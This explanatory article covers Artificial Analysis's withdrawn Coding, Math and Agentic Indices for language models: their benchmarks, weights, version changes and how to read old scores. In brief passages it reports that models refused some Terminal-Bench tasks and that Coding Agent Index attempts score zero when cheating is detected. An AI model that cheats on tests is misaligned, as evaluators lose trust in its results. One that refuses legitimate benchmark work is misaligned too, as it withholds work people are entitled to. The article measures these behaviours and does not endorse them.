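# The Artificial Analysis Coding, Math and Agentic Indices: What They Measured and How to Read Them

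## What the three indices were and whether they still exist

The Artificial Analysis Coding, Math and Agentic Indices were three scores for large language models. Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models and publishes data on their quality, speed and price, issued them alongside its main score, the Intelligence Index. Each combined a few tests of one kind. The Coding Index covered writing programs, the Math Index covered competition mathematics, and the Agentic Index covered tasks that take many steps and require tools.

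None of the three indices is a current score. As of 3 December 2026, Artificial Analysis stated in the documentation for its data API that it "no longer publishes a Coding Index or an Agentic Index". The Math Index lost its last benchmark in January 2026. Old values still appear in model announcements, in datasets, and on platforms that route requests to different models.

### A narrower score beside the headline

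A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of marking the answers. A composite score averages the results of several benchmarks, often with weights. In 2024 Artificial Analysis published a composite called the Quality Index, which averaged four benchmarks (MMLU, GPQA Diamond, MATH-500 and HumanEval). For some older models, the company estimated the score from the AI labs' own claimed results.

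The Intelligence Index is larger. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis based v5.0.1 on nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories (Knowledge Work, Coding, Science and General). Most of the nine produce a percentage. AA-Briefcase, the company's own test of office work, instead produces an Elo rating, which is computed from pairwise comparisons of models' work and has no natural maximum. To include it in the average, the company subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and caps the result between 0 and 1, so a rating of 1,500 counts as 50%.

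An average like this hides differences between categories. For example, a model that scores 40 in all four categories has the same overall score as one that scores 60 in Coding, 20 in Knowledge Work and 40 in the other two. Someone choosing a programming assistant would want the second model, while someone automating office work would want the first. A sub-index showed such differences. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, shows a profile of category scores for the same purpose in his gallery of language models, and copies the overall score directly from Artificial Analysis.

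### How the company tests a model

The sub-indices and the Intelligence Index shared one test procedure. Artificial Analysis runs the benchmarks itself, which matters because a lab that reports its own model's results can pick the prompt, the settings and the number of attempts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, republishes Artificial Analysis's results on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, and confirms that they come from the company's own runs and not from SciCode's creators.

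Every model receives the same written instructions, with no worked examples ("zero-shot"). Artificial Analysis sets the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to 0 for ordinary models and 0.6 for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. It uses a different temperature if the model's developer recommends one. Ordinary models may write up to 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, while reasoning models may write as much as their developer allows. The company's phrase "identical conditions" is therefore accurate for the questions and prompts, but only roughly accurate for the settings. That seems a reasonable compromise, since a low cap on length would cut some reasoning models off before they answered.

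If a request to a model fails for technical reasons, the company's software retries it up to 30 times, and staff then review any questions that still have no answer. The company withholds a result if persistent failures have distorted it. However, a proprietary model may lose the point for a question if every available service for that model blocks it, an effect the company considers immaterial.

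The usual measure is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves on a single attempt. When the company runs a benchmark several times, it averages over all the attempts:

pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

Here each p is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and k is the total number of attempts. The company made ten attempts per question on several benchmarks, including AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition. A model with 270 correct answers out of the 300 attempts scored 90%. Repetition makes the score more stable but doesn't make the test easier, because a model that solves a problem five times in ten gets half the credit for it.

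Marking depends on the kind of task. For AIME, a script compared the model's answer with the key, and a second language model served as a backup to judge whether two differently written expressions were equal. For programming tasks, software extracts the code from the reply and runs it against tests. Agentic tasks can be marked on the final outcome, such as whether a simulated customer's mobile data works again at the end of a support call. Small set-up choices can also make Artificial Analysis's scores differ from other people's. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems, the company kept the original task prompt but left out the system prompts that the benchmark's own team uses, so its scores may not match the team's leaderboard.

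Agentic tasks also need a harness, the software that gives a model its tools, runs its commands and returns the results. The same model can get different results with different harnesses. In v4.3 of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis changed the harness for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, from Terminus 2 to mini-SWE-agent and introduced a new set of tasks. A model's Terminal-Bench scores before and after that change therefore differ for at least two reasons, and readers can't separate their effects using the scores alone.

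Benchmarks also become less useful over time through saturation and contamination. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so high that it no longer separates them. Artificial Analysis (2026) said it dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, for this reason in June. Contamination occurs when test questions or answers appear in a model's training data, which lets the model score partly from memory. The usual defence is to keep the questions or answers private. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched v4.2 in September, private material made up 40% of the Intelligence Index's weight, twice the share in v4.1. The company said the purpose was to stop labs from gaming the tests, but a private test also protects against questions leaking into training data by accident.

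### From first appearance to withdrawal

The table sets the traces of the three sub-indices beside the version of the Intelligence Index in force at the time.

| Version and start date | What happened to the sub-indices |
|---|---|
| v2.0, 11 February 2025 | Coding Index and Math Index in use by 23 February |
| v2.1, 5 August 2025; v2.2, 6 August 2025 | AIME 2025 replaces two older mathematics benchmarks in the Intelligence Index |
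| v3.0, 2 September 2025 | First agentic benchmarks enter the Intelligence Index; Agentic Index possible from here |
| v4.0, January 2026 | AIME 2025 leaves, and the Math Index has no benchmark left; Coding Index still in circulation on 7 June |
| v4.1, June 2026 | Agentic Index still on the company's translated pages on 5 August |
| v4.1.1 to v4.3.2, August to October 2026 | Agentic Index absent from the company's list by 25 October |
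| v5.0 to v5.0.2, October to December 2026 | Coding and Agentic fields "always null" on 3 December |

Artificial Analysis introduced the Coding and Math Indices by February 2025, and probably in that month. The earliest dated mention of either is a short news item of 23 February 2025, *Grok 3 Beta Catapults in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Provence, 2025), which listed both with their components and some scores. If the indices came in with v2.0, which began 12 days before that item, their start date is nearly certain to within two weeks. But the company's version history gives only dates for v2.0, with no list of changes, so they may have started earlier.

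The Agentic Index was probably introduced between September 2025 and the end of July 2026. It is unlikely to predate v3.0, when the two benchmarks that Artificial Analysis labelled "agentic workflows" joined the Intelligence Index. Aigazine, a news site, mentions an agentic performance index beside v3.0 scores, which would put the introduction before January 2026, but one loose phrase on a minor site is weak evidence. In February 2026, Artificial Analysis' *API Access* advertised "intelligence, coding, and math indices" and no agentic one, though the website could have shown the index before the API supplied it. The first firm evidence is from 1 August 2026, when OpenRouter's *AABenchmarkEntry*, the data format in which that routing platform passes on Artificial Analysis' scores, had fields for the intelligence, coding and agentic indices.

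The same two documents help date the end of the Math Index. The company was still advertising it in February 2026, a month after dropping AIME 2025 from the Intelligence Index, but by August OpenRouter had no field for it. The February text may have been out of date, or the API may still have been supplying old values for older models. Either way, the index had no basis for scoring new models once AIME 2025 was retired. The December API documentation does not mention the index, even among the fields that are now empty.

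The withdrawal of the Agentic Index can be dated to a window of about eleven weeks. On 5 August 2026, the Japanese and German editions of Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indices* still listed it as a measure of performance in "agentic workflows", covering behaviours including tool use, planning and autonomy. By 25 October, it was gone from the Korean list published under v4.3.2. Translated pages can lag behind the English ones, so Artificial Analysis may have decided to withdraw the index somewhat earlier than these dates suggest.

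There is less evidence about when the Coding Index was withdrawn. On 7 June 2026, MEO Advisors carried a ranking of 82 models by Coding Index, credited to Artificial Analysis. OpenRouter's data format still included a field for the index on 1 August, but this proves little because the format allows the field to be empty. Artificial Analysis's translated lists of 5 August omitted the index. It was withdrawn between June and the start of December 2026, perhaps before August.

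Artificial Analysis gives neither a date nor a reason in its API documentation. It revised the Intelligence Index five times between 6 August and 25 October, replacing several agentic and coding benchmarks. One guess is that the old sub-indices no longer fitted its tests.

The fields are still in the API, because Artificial Analysis deprecates fields rather than renaming them. A program that requests `artificial_analysis_coding_index` or `artificial_analysis_agentic_index` gets a null for every model. A null means "not measured" or "not applicable", never zero, so a dataset that converts nulls to zeros will wrongly show every model scoring zero.

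On 19 November, Artificial Analysis's English list of indexes included none of the three. It had the Intelligence Index, several specialised scores and six indexes for professional fields such as law and engineering. The list was unchanged on 4 December, when the web address for the old Agentic Index led to the general list. The address for coding is more likely to mislead readers because it now shows the Coding Agent Index, a different score that rates a model together with its harness. The Intelligence Index also still has a category called "Coding".

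### Version numbers, and why a bare score means little

Artificial Analysis numbers the editions of the Intelligence Index in the way software companies number releases. In v4.1.1, the 4 is the major version, the first 1 the minor version and the last 1 the patch. Artificial Analysis defines the three levels as follows:

- A major version brings a substantial change to what the index is or how to interpret it. The company advises interpreting scores within one major version.
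- A minor version changes the method inside a major version: the benchmarks, the selection of tasks, the graders, the weights or the conversion of raw results into points.
- A patch makes less significant changes of the same kinds, such as a new grader or a new edition of a dataset.

Scores may change with any version update, including a patch. The version field in the API leaves out the patch number, so v4.1 and v4.1.1 look the same there.

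Patch releases usually change scores only slightly. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the graders of three benchmarks and updated another in v4.1.1, on 6 August, most models' scores changed by less than a point, although one rose by 2.7. A major version can change every model's score. The Decoder reported in January that the top score fell from 73 to 50 with v4.0 because harder tests had replaced easier ones.

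However, the official advice looks too lenient about minor versions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60 under v4.1 in June 2026 and 50 under v4.3 in September. Both versions belong to major version 4, so someone who followed the advice and compared scores across them could have mistaken a change of tests for a ten-point difference between models. It is safer to compare scores only within the same minor version, and to ignore gaps of a point or two when the patch is unknown.

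A sub-index was more sensitive to such changes than the headline score because it had fewer components. If one of two equally weighted benchmarks changes, half of the score is based on something new. The same benchmark can also yield different results if its grading changes. In v4.2, the company raised the time limit for grading SciCode, which had been part of the Coding Index from early on, from 60 to 300 seconds, and correct programs that had failed for being too slow began to pass.

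The API documentation has a version field for the Intelligence Index but none for the Coding or Agentic Index. To match a sub-index score to a version, a reader has to find the date the score was copied and look up the Intelligence Index version in use that day. The month is not always enough, because there were ten versions in 2026 up to 3 December, and v2.1 lasted a single day in August 2025.

Many copies lack even that. The model catalogue of Nous Research, an AI developer that also sells access to models, has an entry with an intelligence index of 51.1, a coding index of 68.8 and an agentic index of 43.1, but no version or date. An intelligence score of 51.1 would have been the highest when v4.0 launched in January 2026, 12 points behind the leader under v4.1.1 in August, and about two points behind under v4.3 in September. The coding and agentic scores are even harder to interpret, because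 the same number could have come from different sets of benchmarks.

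## Reading a Coding Index score: its benchmarks, version by version

A Coding Index score from February 2025 and one from February 2026 share only one component, SciCode. In 2025 the other component was LiveCodeBench, a set of problems from programming contests. A year later it was Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of tasks that a model carries out at the command line, which made up two thirds of the score.

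The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* covers the Intelligence Index but not the sub-indices. A benchmark that joined or left the Intelligence Index did not necessarily join or leave the Coding Index at the same time, so the table lists the two indices separately.

| Intelligence Index version | Coding benchmarks in use | What went into the Coding Index |
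|---|---|---|
| v2.0 to v2.2, February to September 2025 | LiveCodeBench, SciCode | The same two |
| v3.0, September to December 2025 | LiveCodeBench, SciCode, Terminal-Bench Hard | LiveCodeBench and SciCode; Terminal-Bench Hard probable |
| v4.0, January to June 2026 | Terminal-Bench Hard, SciCode | The same two, confirmed |
| v4.1 and v4.1.1, June to September 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, SciCode | Probably the same two |
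| v4.2, September 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, SciCode | No sign that the index was still in use |
| v4.3 to v4.3.2, September to October 2026 | Terminal-Bench 4.0, SciCode | No sign that the index was still in use |
| v5.0 onwards, from October 2026 | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | No sign of an index; none on 3 December |

The evidence is best for v4.0. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026), published when Google released the model in February, ranked it first on the Coding Index, with the highest score in "both" Terminal-Bench Hard and SciCode. An outside directory page from the same month, *Artificial Analysis Coding Index*, lists the same two components. LiveCodeBench was therefore no longer part of the Coding Index by then, as well as being absent from the Intelligence Index.

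It is less clear when Terminal-Bench Hard was added to the Coding Index. It joined the Intelligence Index with v3.0 under the label "agentic workflows", so it may not have counted as a coding benchmark until v4.0. A Coding Index score from late 2025 could therefore be based on either two or three benchmarks.

### Contest problems and steps of scientific programs

LiveCodeBench takes its problems from three contest websites: LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. A typical problem describes a puzzle, such as finding the shortest route across a grid, and the model writes a short Python program that solves it. Some problems come with the first lines of a function for the model to complete. For the others, the program must read the puzzle's data as text and print the answer. The model sends its program in a single reply.

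Naman Jain and colleagues designed LiveCodeBench to resist contamination. According to their abstract, which Artificial Analysis' *LiveCodeBench Benchmark Leaderboard* reproduces, they keep collecting new contest problems, and the collection held more than 500 from May 2023 to May 2024. A model can't have memorised a problem that appeared after its training data ended, but a fixed batch of problems loses this protection as newer models train on newer data. LiveCodeBench was also close to saturation by the end. The three best scores Artificial Analysis recorded were 91.7%, 90.8% and 89.6%.

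SciCode is closer to a researcher's work. It has 80 laboratory problems from 16 scientific disciplines, divided into 288 steps. A problem might be to simulate how a group of atoms moves, with one step calculating the forces between them and a later one updating their positions. For each step, the model receives the code for the earlier steps and a function header. It then writes the function in Python, and the function has to pass the benchmark's tests.

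Artificial Analysis ran SciCode in a fairly forgiving way. Its prompt included background notes by scientists, so the model did not have to recall all the relevant science. The company also gave credit for each step, since the score, as Epoch AI explains, is the share of subproblems whose code passes the tests. A model that scores 59% has usually completed less than 59% of the 80 full problems, because a single failed step spoils the whole program.

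### Terminal-Bench and the move to longer tasks

Terminal-Bench tests whether a model can finish a job through a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. Researchers at Stanford University develop it with the Laude Institute and open-source contributors. In one typical task, `configure-git-webserver`, the model has to set up a server that accepts files through Git, the standard tool for sharing code, and publishes them as a web page. The model enters commands, reads the output and decides what to do next. Tests then check the result, and the model gets credit only if every test passes.

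For Terminal-Bench Hard, Artificial Analysis used 44 tasks from the benchmark's "hard" subset and ran each three times. The v3.0 edition had a few more tasks, which the company dropped in v4.0 because they relied on outside resources that caused problems. In each step, a model reviewed the state of the machine and planned its next commands. An attempt ended after 100 steps, two hours or a million input tokens, whichever came first. Artificial Analysis found that these limits mainly stopped models that were already stuck in loops.

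With these tasks, the Coding Index began to measure more than writing code. A contest problem tests whether a model can devise a correct algorithm and write it down in one go. A terminal task also tests whether the model can notice its own errors, recover from them and keep track of a long job. The harness affects the result too, which it could not do when the model only returned a program. Some of the 44 tasks, such as installing Windows XP, recovering a password and playing the text adventure game Zork, aren't programming in the everyday sense.

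A model that wrote excellent short programs but struggled with long tasks would have scored lower on the new mix than on the old one. The change made the index more useful to people who wanted a programming agent, but less useful to people who wanted single functions on request, for whom the SciCode score alone was probably a better guide.

Artificial Analysis later replaced Terminal-Bench Hard twice in the Intelligence Index. The number of tasks, the limits and eventually the harness all changed.

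| Terminal-Bench version | Tasks | Harness | Step limit | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 44 | Terminus 2 | 100 | 2 hours |
| 2.1 | 89 | Terminus 2 | 250 | 2 hours, or more if the task allows it |
| 4.0 | 66 | mini-SWE-agent | 500 | 8 hours |

Terminal-Bench 2.1 kept the 89 tasks of version 2.0 and corrected faulty instructions and environments. Artificial Analysis also removed the token limit. It skipped version 3.0. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team cut eight of version 3.0's tasks and repaired another 19. Of the eight, two were saturated, two were tasks that models refused to do, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

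The team has also adopted a rule for numbering versions. The first number changes when the tasks or the working environment change, so testers must run the models again. If only the second number changes, they can regrade the existing work. Scores on versions 2.1 and 4.0 therefore come from separate runs, while a 4.1 score can come from the same run as a 4.0 score.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 moved even further from ordinary programming, with tasks that include processing medical claims and transcribing choral music from a recording. Models also have more room to improve on it than they did on LiveCodeBench. The best score in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* was 67.2% in early December 2026.

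### The formula behind a v4.0 score

The published scores show that the Coding Index's two components did not count equally in v4.0. The outside directory page from February 2026 describes the index as an average of its benchmarks, which most readers would take to mean equal weighting.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview makes a good test because copies of its Coding Index and both component scores survive. MEO Advisors' *AA Coding Index* (2026) gives the model's index as 55.5. An outside benchmark site's page, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, gives the same figure, along with scores of 53.8% on Terminal-Bench Hard and 58.9% on SciCode. These component scores agree with the rounded 54% and 59% that Artificial Analysis published.

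A plain mean of the two components is too high:

(53.8 + 58.9) / 2 = 56.35

Counting Terminal-Bench Hard twice gives the published score:

(2 × 53.8 + 58.9) / 3 = 166.5 / 3 = 55.5

Solving for the weight of Terminal-Bench Hard gives (58.9 − 55.5) / (58.9 − 53.8), or about 67%. All three published numbers are rounded, so the true weight could be anywhere from about 65% to 69%. An equal split is well outside that range.

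The weights probably came from the Intelligence Index. In v4.1, Artificial Analysis gave Terminal-Bench 16% of the headline score and SciCode 8%, which is the same ratio of two to one. The coding category as a whole had 25% in v4.0, so the same ratio would have meant 16.7% and 8.3%. One model can't prove that the company treated every model alike, but a match this close is unlikely to be a coincidence. The formula for v4.0 was then:

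Coding Index = (2 × Terminal-Bench Hard + SciCode) / 3

Under this formula, solving one more terminal task in all three attempts added 1.5 points to the Coding Index. A model had to solve about 13 more SciCode steps to gain as much.

Readers can also use the formula to calculate a missing component. SciCode equals three times the Coding Index minus twice Terminal-Bench Hard, give or take a quarter of a point for rounding. On 7 June 2026, Kwaipilot's KAT-Coder-Pro V2 had a Coding Index of 45.6 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 46.4. MEO Advisors' *Terminal-Bench Hard* (2026) puts them at 49.2% and 46.2% on that benchmark, so their SciCode scores must have been about 38.4% and 46.8%. KAT-Coder-Pro V2 was therefore roughly eight points weaker at scientific programming, although the two models' Coding Index scores differed by less than one point.

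Some old models' scores may not follow the v4.0 formula, which is safe to assume only for a model with both component scores. On that same date, MEO Advisors ranked 82 models by Coding Index but only 79 by Terminal-Bench Hard, so at least three had a coding score with no Terminal-Bench Hard result listed. Artificial Analysis may have kept their scores from an earlier version, or it may have used SciCode alone. The list also gives OpenAI's GPT-4o a score of 24.2 for the May 2024 edition and 16.6 for the August one. Different formulas would explain so large a gap, though the list doesn't prove it.

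### What the formula implies for later versions

The undated Nous Research entry, which paired a coding index of 68.8 with an intelligence index of 51.1, probably dates from after v4.0, when Terminal-Bench 2.1 had replaced Terminal-Bench Hard. The best Terminal-Bench Hard score on 7 June was 60.6%. Under the v4.0 formula, a model with that score would have needed 85% on SciCode to reach a Coding Index of 68.8, but the leader in February had only 59%. The entry's low intelligence index makes a v4.0 date even less plausible, since Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an intelligence index of 57.2 under v4.0 and a much lower coding score. This indirect evidence is the main reason to think the v4.1 change applied to the Coding Index.

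Artificial Analysis changed the weights of Terminal-Bench and SciCode to 10% each in v4.2 and kept them there in v4.3. If the Coding Index was still in use and still followed those weights, it became a plain mean of the two benchmarks in September 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's two v4.0 results would then have produced a score of 56.35 instead of 55.5. The Coding Index may never have changed this way, because its last firmly dated scores are from June.

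Intelligence Index v5.0 dropped SciCode and made FrontierCode 2.0 the larger part of the coding category, at 15% of the headline score compared with 10% for Terminal-Bench. FrontierCode comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Each of its 132 tasks calls for a change to a real open-source project and is meant to test whether the project's maintainers would accept it. Hidden tests and a marking scheme determine the score, with a language model as the judge. An attempt that fails any essential check gets zero.

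Artificial Analysis does not appear to have ever published a Coding Index based on FrontierCode. The v5.0 coding values in Raschka's gallery are specific to that gallery and do not extend the old series.

### The Coding Agent Index is a separate series

Artificial Analysis launched the Coding Agent Index in May 2026, while the Coding Index was still in use, so the newer score did not begin as a new version of the older one. The Coding Agent Index is now at the old coding web address.

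The Coding Agent Index rates a model together with its harness and settings, a combination that Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* calls an "agent variant". One example is OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna running in Devin's command-line program at maximum reasoning effort. The same model in another harness is a different variant and gets its own score. The Coding Index was instead meant to compare models, and in v4.0 Artificial Analysis ran all of them in Terminus 2 for the terminal tasks.

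Version 2.1 of the Coding Agent Index, from November 2026, is a plain mean of three benchmarks:

Coding Agent Index = (FrontierCode-AA 2.0 + Terminal-Bench 4.1 + SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA) / 3

FrontierCode-AA 2.0 is the company's implementation of FrontierCode 2.0. An attempt that passes all the essential checks scores between 70% and 100%, depending on how it does on the less important ones. Terminal-Bench 4.1 has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0, with improved grading. SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, which the company adapted from a Scale AI benchmark, has 124 questions about how a codebase works. An agent might have to trace a behaviour through several files and explain it. An answer passes only if it meets every one of the roughly ten items in that question's marking scheme.

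Each agent attempts all 322 tasks three times. An attempt scores zero if cheating is detected or if it ends because the model or its provider refuses the task on safety grounds. Some agents switch to a second model after a refusal, and Artificial Analysis then scores the finished attempt as usual, so a variant's score can include work by a model other than its main one.

None of the three original benchmarks has stayed the same since v1.0:

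- **Code changes:** SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA gave way to DeepSWE in June 2026. FrontierCode 1.1 took its place in October, followed by FrontierCode-AA 2.0 in November.
- **Terminal work:** The index began with Terminal-Bench 2.0 and moved to 2.1 in August, 4.0 in September and 4.1 in November.
- **Questions about code:** In July, Artificial Analysis replaced a graded score with pass or fail. In October, it changed the judge and reworded 127 of the 1,306 items in the marking scheme.

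Even two Coding Agent Index scores may therefore not be comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* advises interpreting them within the current set of components.

Comparing a Coding Agent Index score with a Coding Index score is even less reliable. SciCode made up a third of a v4.0 Coding Index score but has never been part of the Coding Agent Index. Both indices used a version of Terminal-Bench, but with different weights and different rules about the harness. If a model scored 55.5 on the Coding Index and an agent built on it scores 65 on the Coding Agent Index, the difference is not a measure of progress. The Coding Agent Index also has its own version numbers, so its v2.1 is unrelated to v2.1 of the Intelligence Index.

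## Reading a Math Index or Agentic Index score: what each one tested

A Math Index score from late 2025 is probably a model's result on a single school mathematics contest. An Agentic Index score is harder to interpret because Artificial Analysis described the index in terms of behaviours such as tool use and planning, without naming its benchmarks.

### Contest problems with a short final answer

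MATH-500 consists of 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of high-school competition questions in subjects such as algebra, geometry and number theory. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is harder. Epoch AI considers it one of the two premier high-school mathematics competitions in the United States. Each year's contest has two papers of 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right.

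For AIME 2025, Artificial Analysis told the model to work step by step and put its final answer in a marked box. The marking script used SymPy, a Python library for algebra, to convert the answer to a standard form. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B served as the backup judge, using a prompt written by OpenAI that allowed only trivial simplifications. Under that prompt, 3/2 matches 1.5 and an answer can omit its unit, but 3245/5 does not match 649, although the two are equal. These rules hardly matter for AIME, where every answer is a whole number, but they matter more for MATH-500, where an answer can be a fraction or an algebraic expression.

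Scores depended only on the final answer, so a model got full credit for reaching the right number through a flawed argument and no credit for a good argument with one slip in the last line.

### The change of August 2025

On 5 August 2025, Artificial Analysis replaced MATH-500 and AIME 2024 with AIME 2025 in the Intelligence Index. The Math Index probably changed at the same time, since AIME 2025 was then the only mathematics benchmark in the Intelligence Index. If so, a later Math Index score is the model's pass@1 on AIME 2025.

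A Math Index score based on AIME 2025 alone should be identical to the model's AIME 2025 score in a dataset that has both columns. If the AIME 2025 column is missing, readers can check the decimal instead. Each of the 300 attempts at AIME 2025 is worth a third of a point, so a score rounded to one decimal place must end in .0, .3 or .7. A Math Index of 89.5 can't come from AIME 2025 alone and is probably from the older mix.

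The older mix produced higher scores that were closer together. MATH-500 was easy for strong models by then, and the three best scores in Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* are 99.4%, 99.2% and 99.2%. If the two older benchmarks counted equally, a model with 99% on MATH-500 and 80% on AIME 2024 would have a Math Index of 89.5. Another model with the same MATH-500 score and 90% on AIME 2024 would be only five points ahead on the index. With AIME 2025 alone, a ten-point lead on the benchmark would also be a ten-point lead on the index.

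### Why the Math Index ended

AIME 2025 stayed in the Intelligence Index for about five months. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, has the top score in Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark* at 99.0%. GPT-5 Codex follows with 98.7% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview with 97.0%. Those scores correspond to three, four and nine failures in 300 attempts.

*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 96.88% for GPT-5.2 and 96.68% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, without naming the tester. Artificial Analysis's usual procedure of 300 attempts can't produce the GPT-5.2 figure, because the nearest possible scores are 96.67% and 97.0%. Both sets of figures still show that the benchmark was saturated, and Artificial Analysis dropped it in v4.0.

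Contamination may have raised the models' scores. The contest took place in early 2025, so a model trained later that year could have seen the problems and their solutions, and readers can't tell from its score alone how much it relied on memory rather than skill. Epoch AI limited its own analysis of mathematics competitions to 2025 contests to reduce this risk, but that precaution becomes less effective with each new generation of models.

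The Math Index also never tested proofs. An AIME contestant only has to find a number, while an olympiad contestant has to write a proof that convinces a grader. According to Epoch AI, some experimental models solved all but the hardest of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The index didn't test research mathematics either, which has no answer key and involves finding questions worth asking. Two models with a Math Index of 97 could therefore have differed greatly in their value to a mathematician.

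The current Intelligence Index has no mathematics category. Some mathematics remains in the Science category, where 17 of the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science come from the mathematical sciences. That benchmark makes up 15% of the headline score, so the 17 tasks account for about 3.6%. The General category includes HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 expert-level questions that draws on a collection that includes mathematics. Artificial Analysis still mentions mathematical tests among its additional evaluations, but none of those it lists is mainly about mathematics. Readers can find contest results on MathArena, the main source of Epoch AI's competition data.

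### What probably went into the Agentic Index

The version history of the Intelligence Index shows which agentic benchmarks were available at each stage. The last column of the table is an inference from that history.

| Intelligence Index version | Agentic benchmarks, with their share of the headline score | Likely content of the Agentic Index |
|---|---|---|
| v3.0, September to December 2025 | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | The same two, if the index existed yet |
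| v4.0, January to June 2026 | GDPval-AA, τ²-Bench Telecom (25% together) | The same two, if the index existed yet |
| v4.1 and v4.1.1, June to September 2026 | GDPval-AA v2 (20%), τ³-Banking (14%) | The same two; the index was in use in early August |
| v4.2, September 2026 | AA-Briefcase (15%), GDPval-AA v2 (10%), τ³-Banking (5%) | The same three, if the index was still in use |
| v4.3 to v4.3.2, September to October 2026 | AA-Briefcase (15%), GDPval-AA v2 (10%), AutomationBench-AA (5%) | The same three, if the index was still in use |
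| v5.0 onwards, from October 2026 | Agents category renamed and changed | No sign of an index |

If an Agentic Index existed under v3.0, it almost certainly combined Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of command-line tasks, with τ²-Bench Telecom, because the Intelligence Index had no other agentic benchmarks. The only hint that the Agentic Index existed that early is Aigazine's loose phrase. If the Agentic Index began with v4.0 or later, it probably never included a terminal benchmark, because Terminal-Bench Hard was by then part of the coding category.

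The best reason to think that the Agentic Index followed the Agents category is that the Coding Index's v4.0 scores fit the likely weights of the coding category. No similar check exists for the Agentic Index. If it worked the same way, the weights that Artificial Analysis published for v4.1 imply:

Agentic Index = (20 × GDPval-AA v2 + 14 × τ³-Banking) / 34

GDPval-AA v2 would then have made up about 59% of the score. The Nous Research catalogue lists an agentic index of 43.1 without a date. That score probably dates from v4.1 or later, so it would mostly reflect work on office documents and, to a lesser extent, banking support. It would not mean that the model completed 43% of a set of tasks.

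### Customer support and business apps

τ²-Bench Telecom simulates a phone company's support line. Victor Barres and colleagues developed it at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. In a typical task, a customer complains that mobile data has stopped working. The model under test plays the support agent, and a second language model plays the customer. The agent can look up the account and change things on the company's side, but it has to talk the customer through any change on the phone itself. The benchmark's designers call this "dual control". It tests whether the agent can give clear instructions as well as use tools.

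Artificial Analysis ran 114 τ²-Bench Telecom tasks three times each, with at most 100 steps per attempt. An attempt earned no credit if the data connection was still broken at the end, even if the conversation was polite. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* lists two models tied for the top score at 99.1% and a third at 98.8%, a difference of one failed attempt out of 342.

Its replacement in v4.1, τ³-Banking, adds a search problem by having the agent work for a financial company with about 700 interconnected policy documents. Some of the tools the agent needs appear only in those documents. To handle a disputed payment, for example, it may have to find the rule that applies, work out whether the customer qualifies for a provisional credit, and make the right changes in the right order. The grader checks the company's database at the end for results such as whether the agent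 opened the dispute. Artificial Analysis ran 97 of these tasks five times each.

AutomationBench-AA replaced τ³-Banking in v4.3 and covers a wider range of office routines. It is Artificial Analysis's version of a benchmark from Zapier, which sells software for connecting business apps. Its 657 private tasks take place in simulated copies of products such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Each task has objectives that the agent must achieve and guardrails, conditions that are true at the start and must still be true at the end.

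Suppose an agent has to send reminders to three customers with overdue bills and record them in a spreadsheet, without contacting a fourth customer who has disputed a charge. If the task has four objectives and the agent achieves three, it gets 75%. If it also emails the fourth customer, it gets zero. The rule is harsh, but it suits work in which the harm from one wrong message can outweigh the benefit of several right ones.

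Partial credit makes the average score higher than the share of workflows a model fully completes. When v4.3 came out, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 68.5%, but Artificial Analysis found that the model completed every objective without breaking a guardrail in only 41.6% of the workflows.

### Office work compared in pairs

Artificial Analysis scores GDPval-AA by comparing models' work, because a report, unlike a bank transfer, has no single right outcome. The benchmark has 220 tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI dataset that covers 44 occupations. A task might include several files and require a budget spreadsheet or a client presentation. The model can search the web and run code, and it submits finished files. Another language model then compares two models' files for the same task, without being told which models produced them, and picks the better set.

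Many such comparisons yield an Elo rating for each model. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means the judge prefers the higher-rated model's work about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points means about 91%. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, so Artificial Analysis has to set the scale by giving something a fixed rating, and it has changed that reference. In v4.1, human experts' work was fixed at 1,000, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1,638. GDPval-AA v2.1 instead fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600. GPT-5.2's 1,428 in v4.0 is on a different scale from both.

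AA-Briefcase has longer and more connected work. Its 91 tasks belong to four business projects, each of which runs over several simulated weeks. An agent might have to extract figures from interview transcripts, Slack messages and spreadsheets one week, and use the results for a board paper the next. It has no internet access, so it must rely on the project's files. Each task is a separate run, however, so the agent does not build on its own earlier work. Later tasks may start from standard files that every model receives. This prevents one early mistake from ruining the whole project, but it also means that AA-Briefcase does not test whether an agent can handle the consequences of its own decisions over several weeks.

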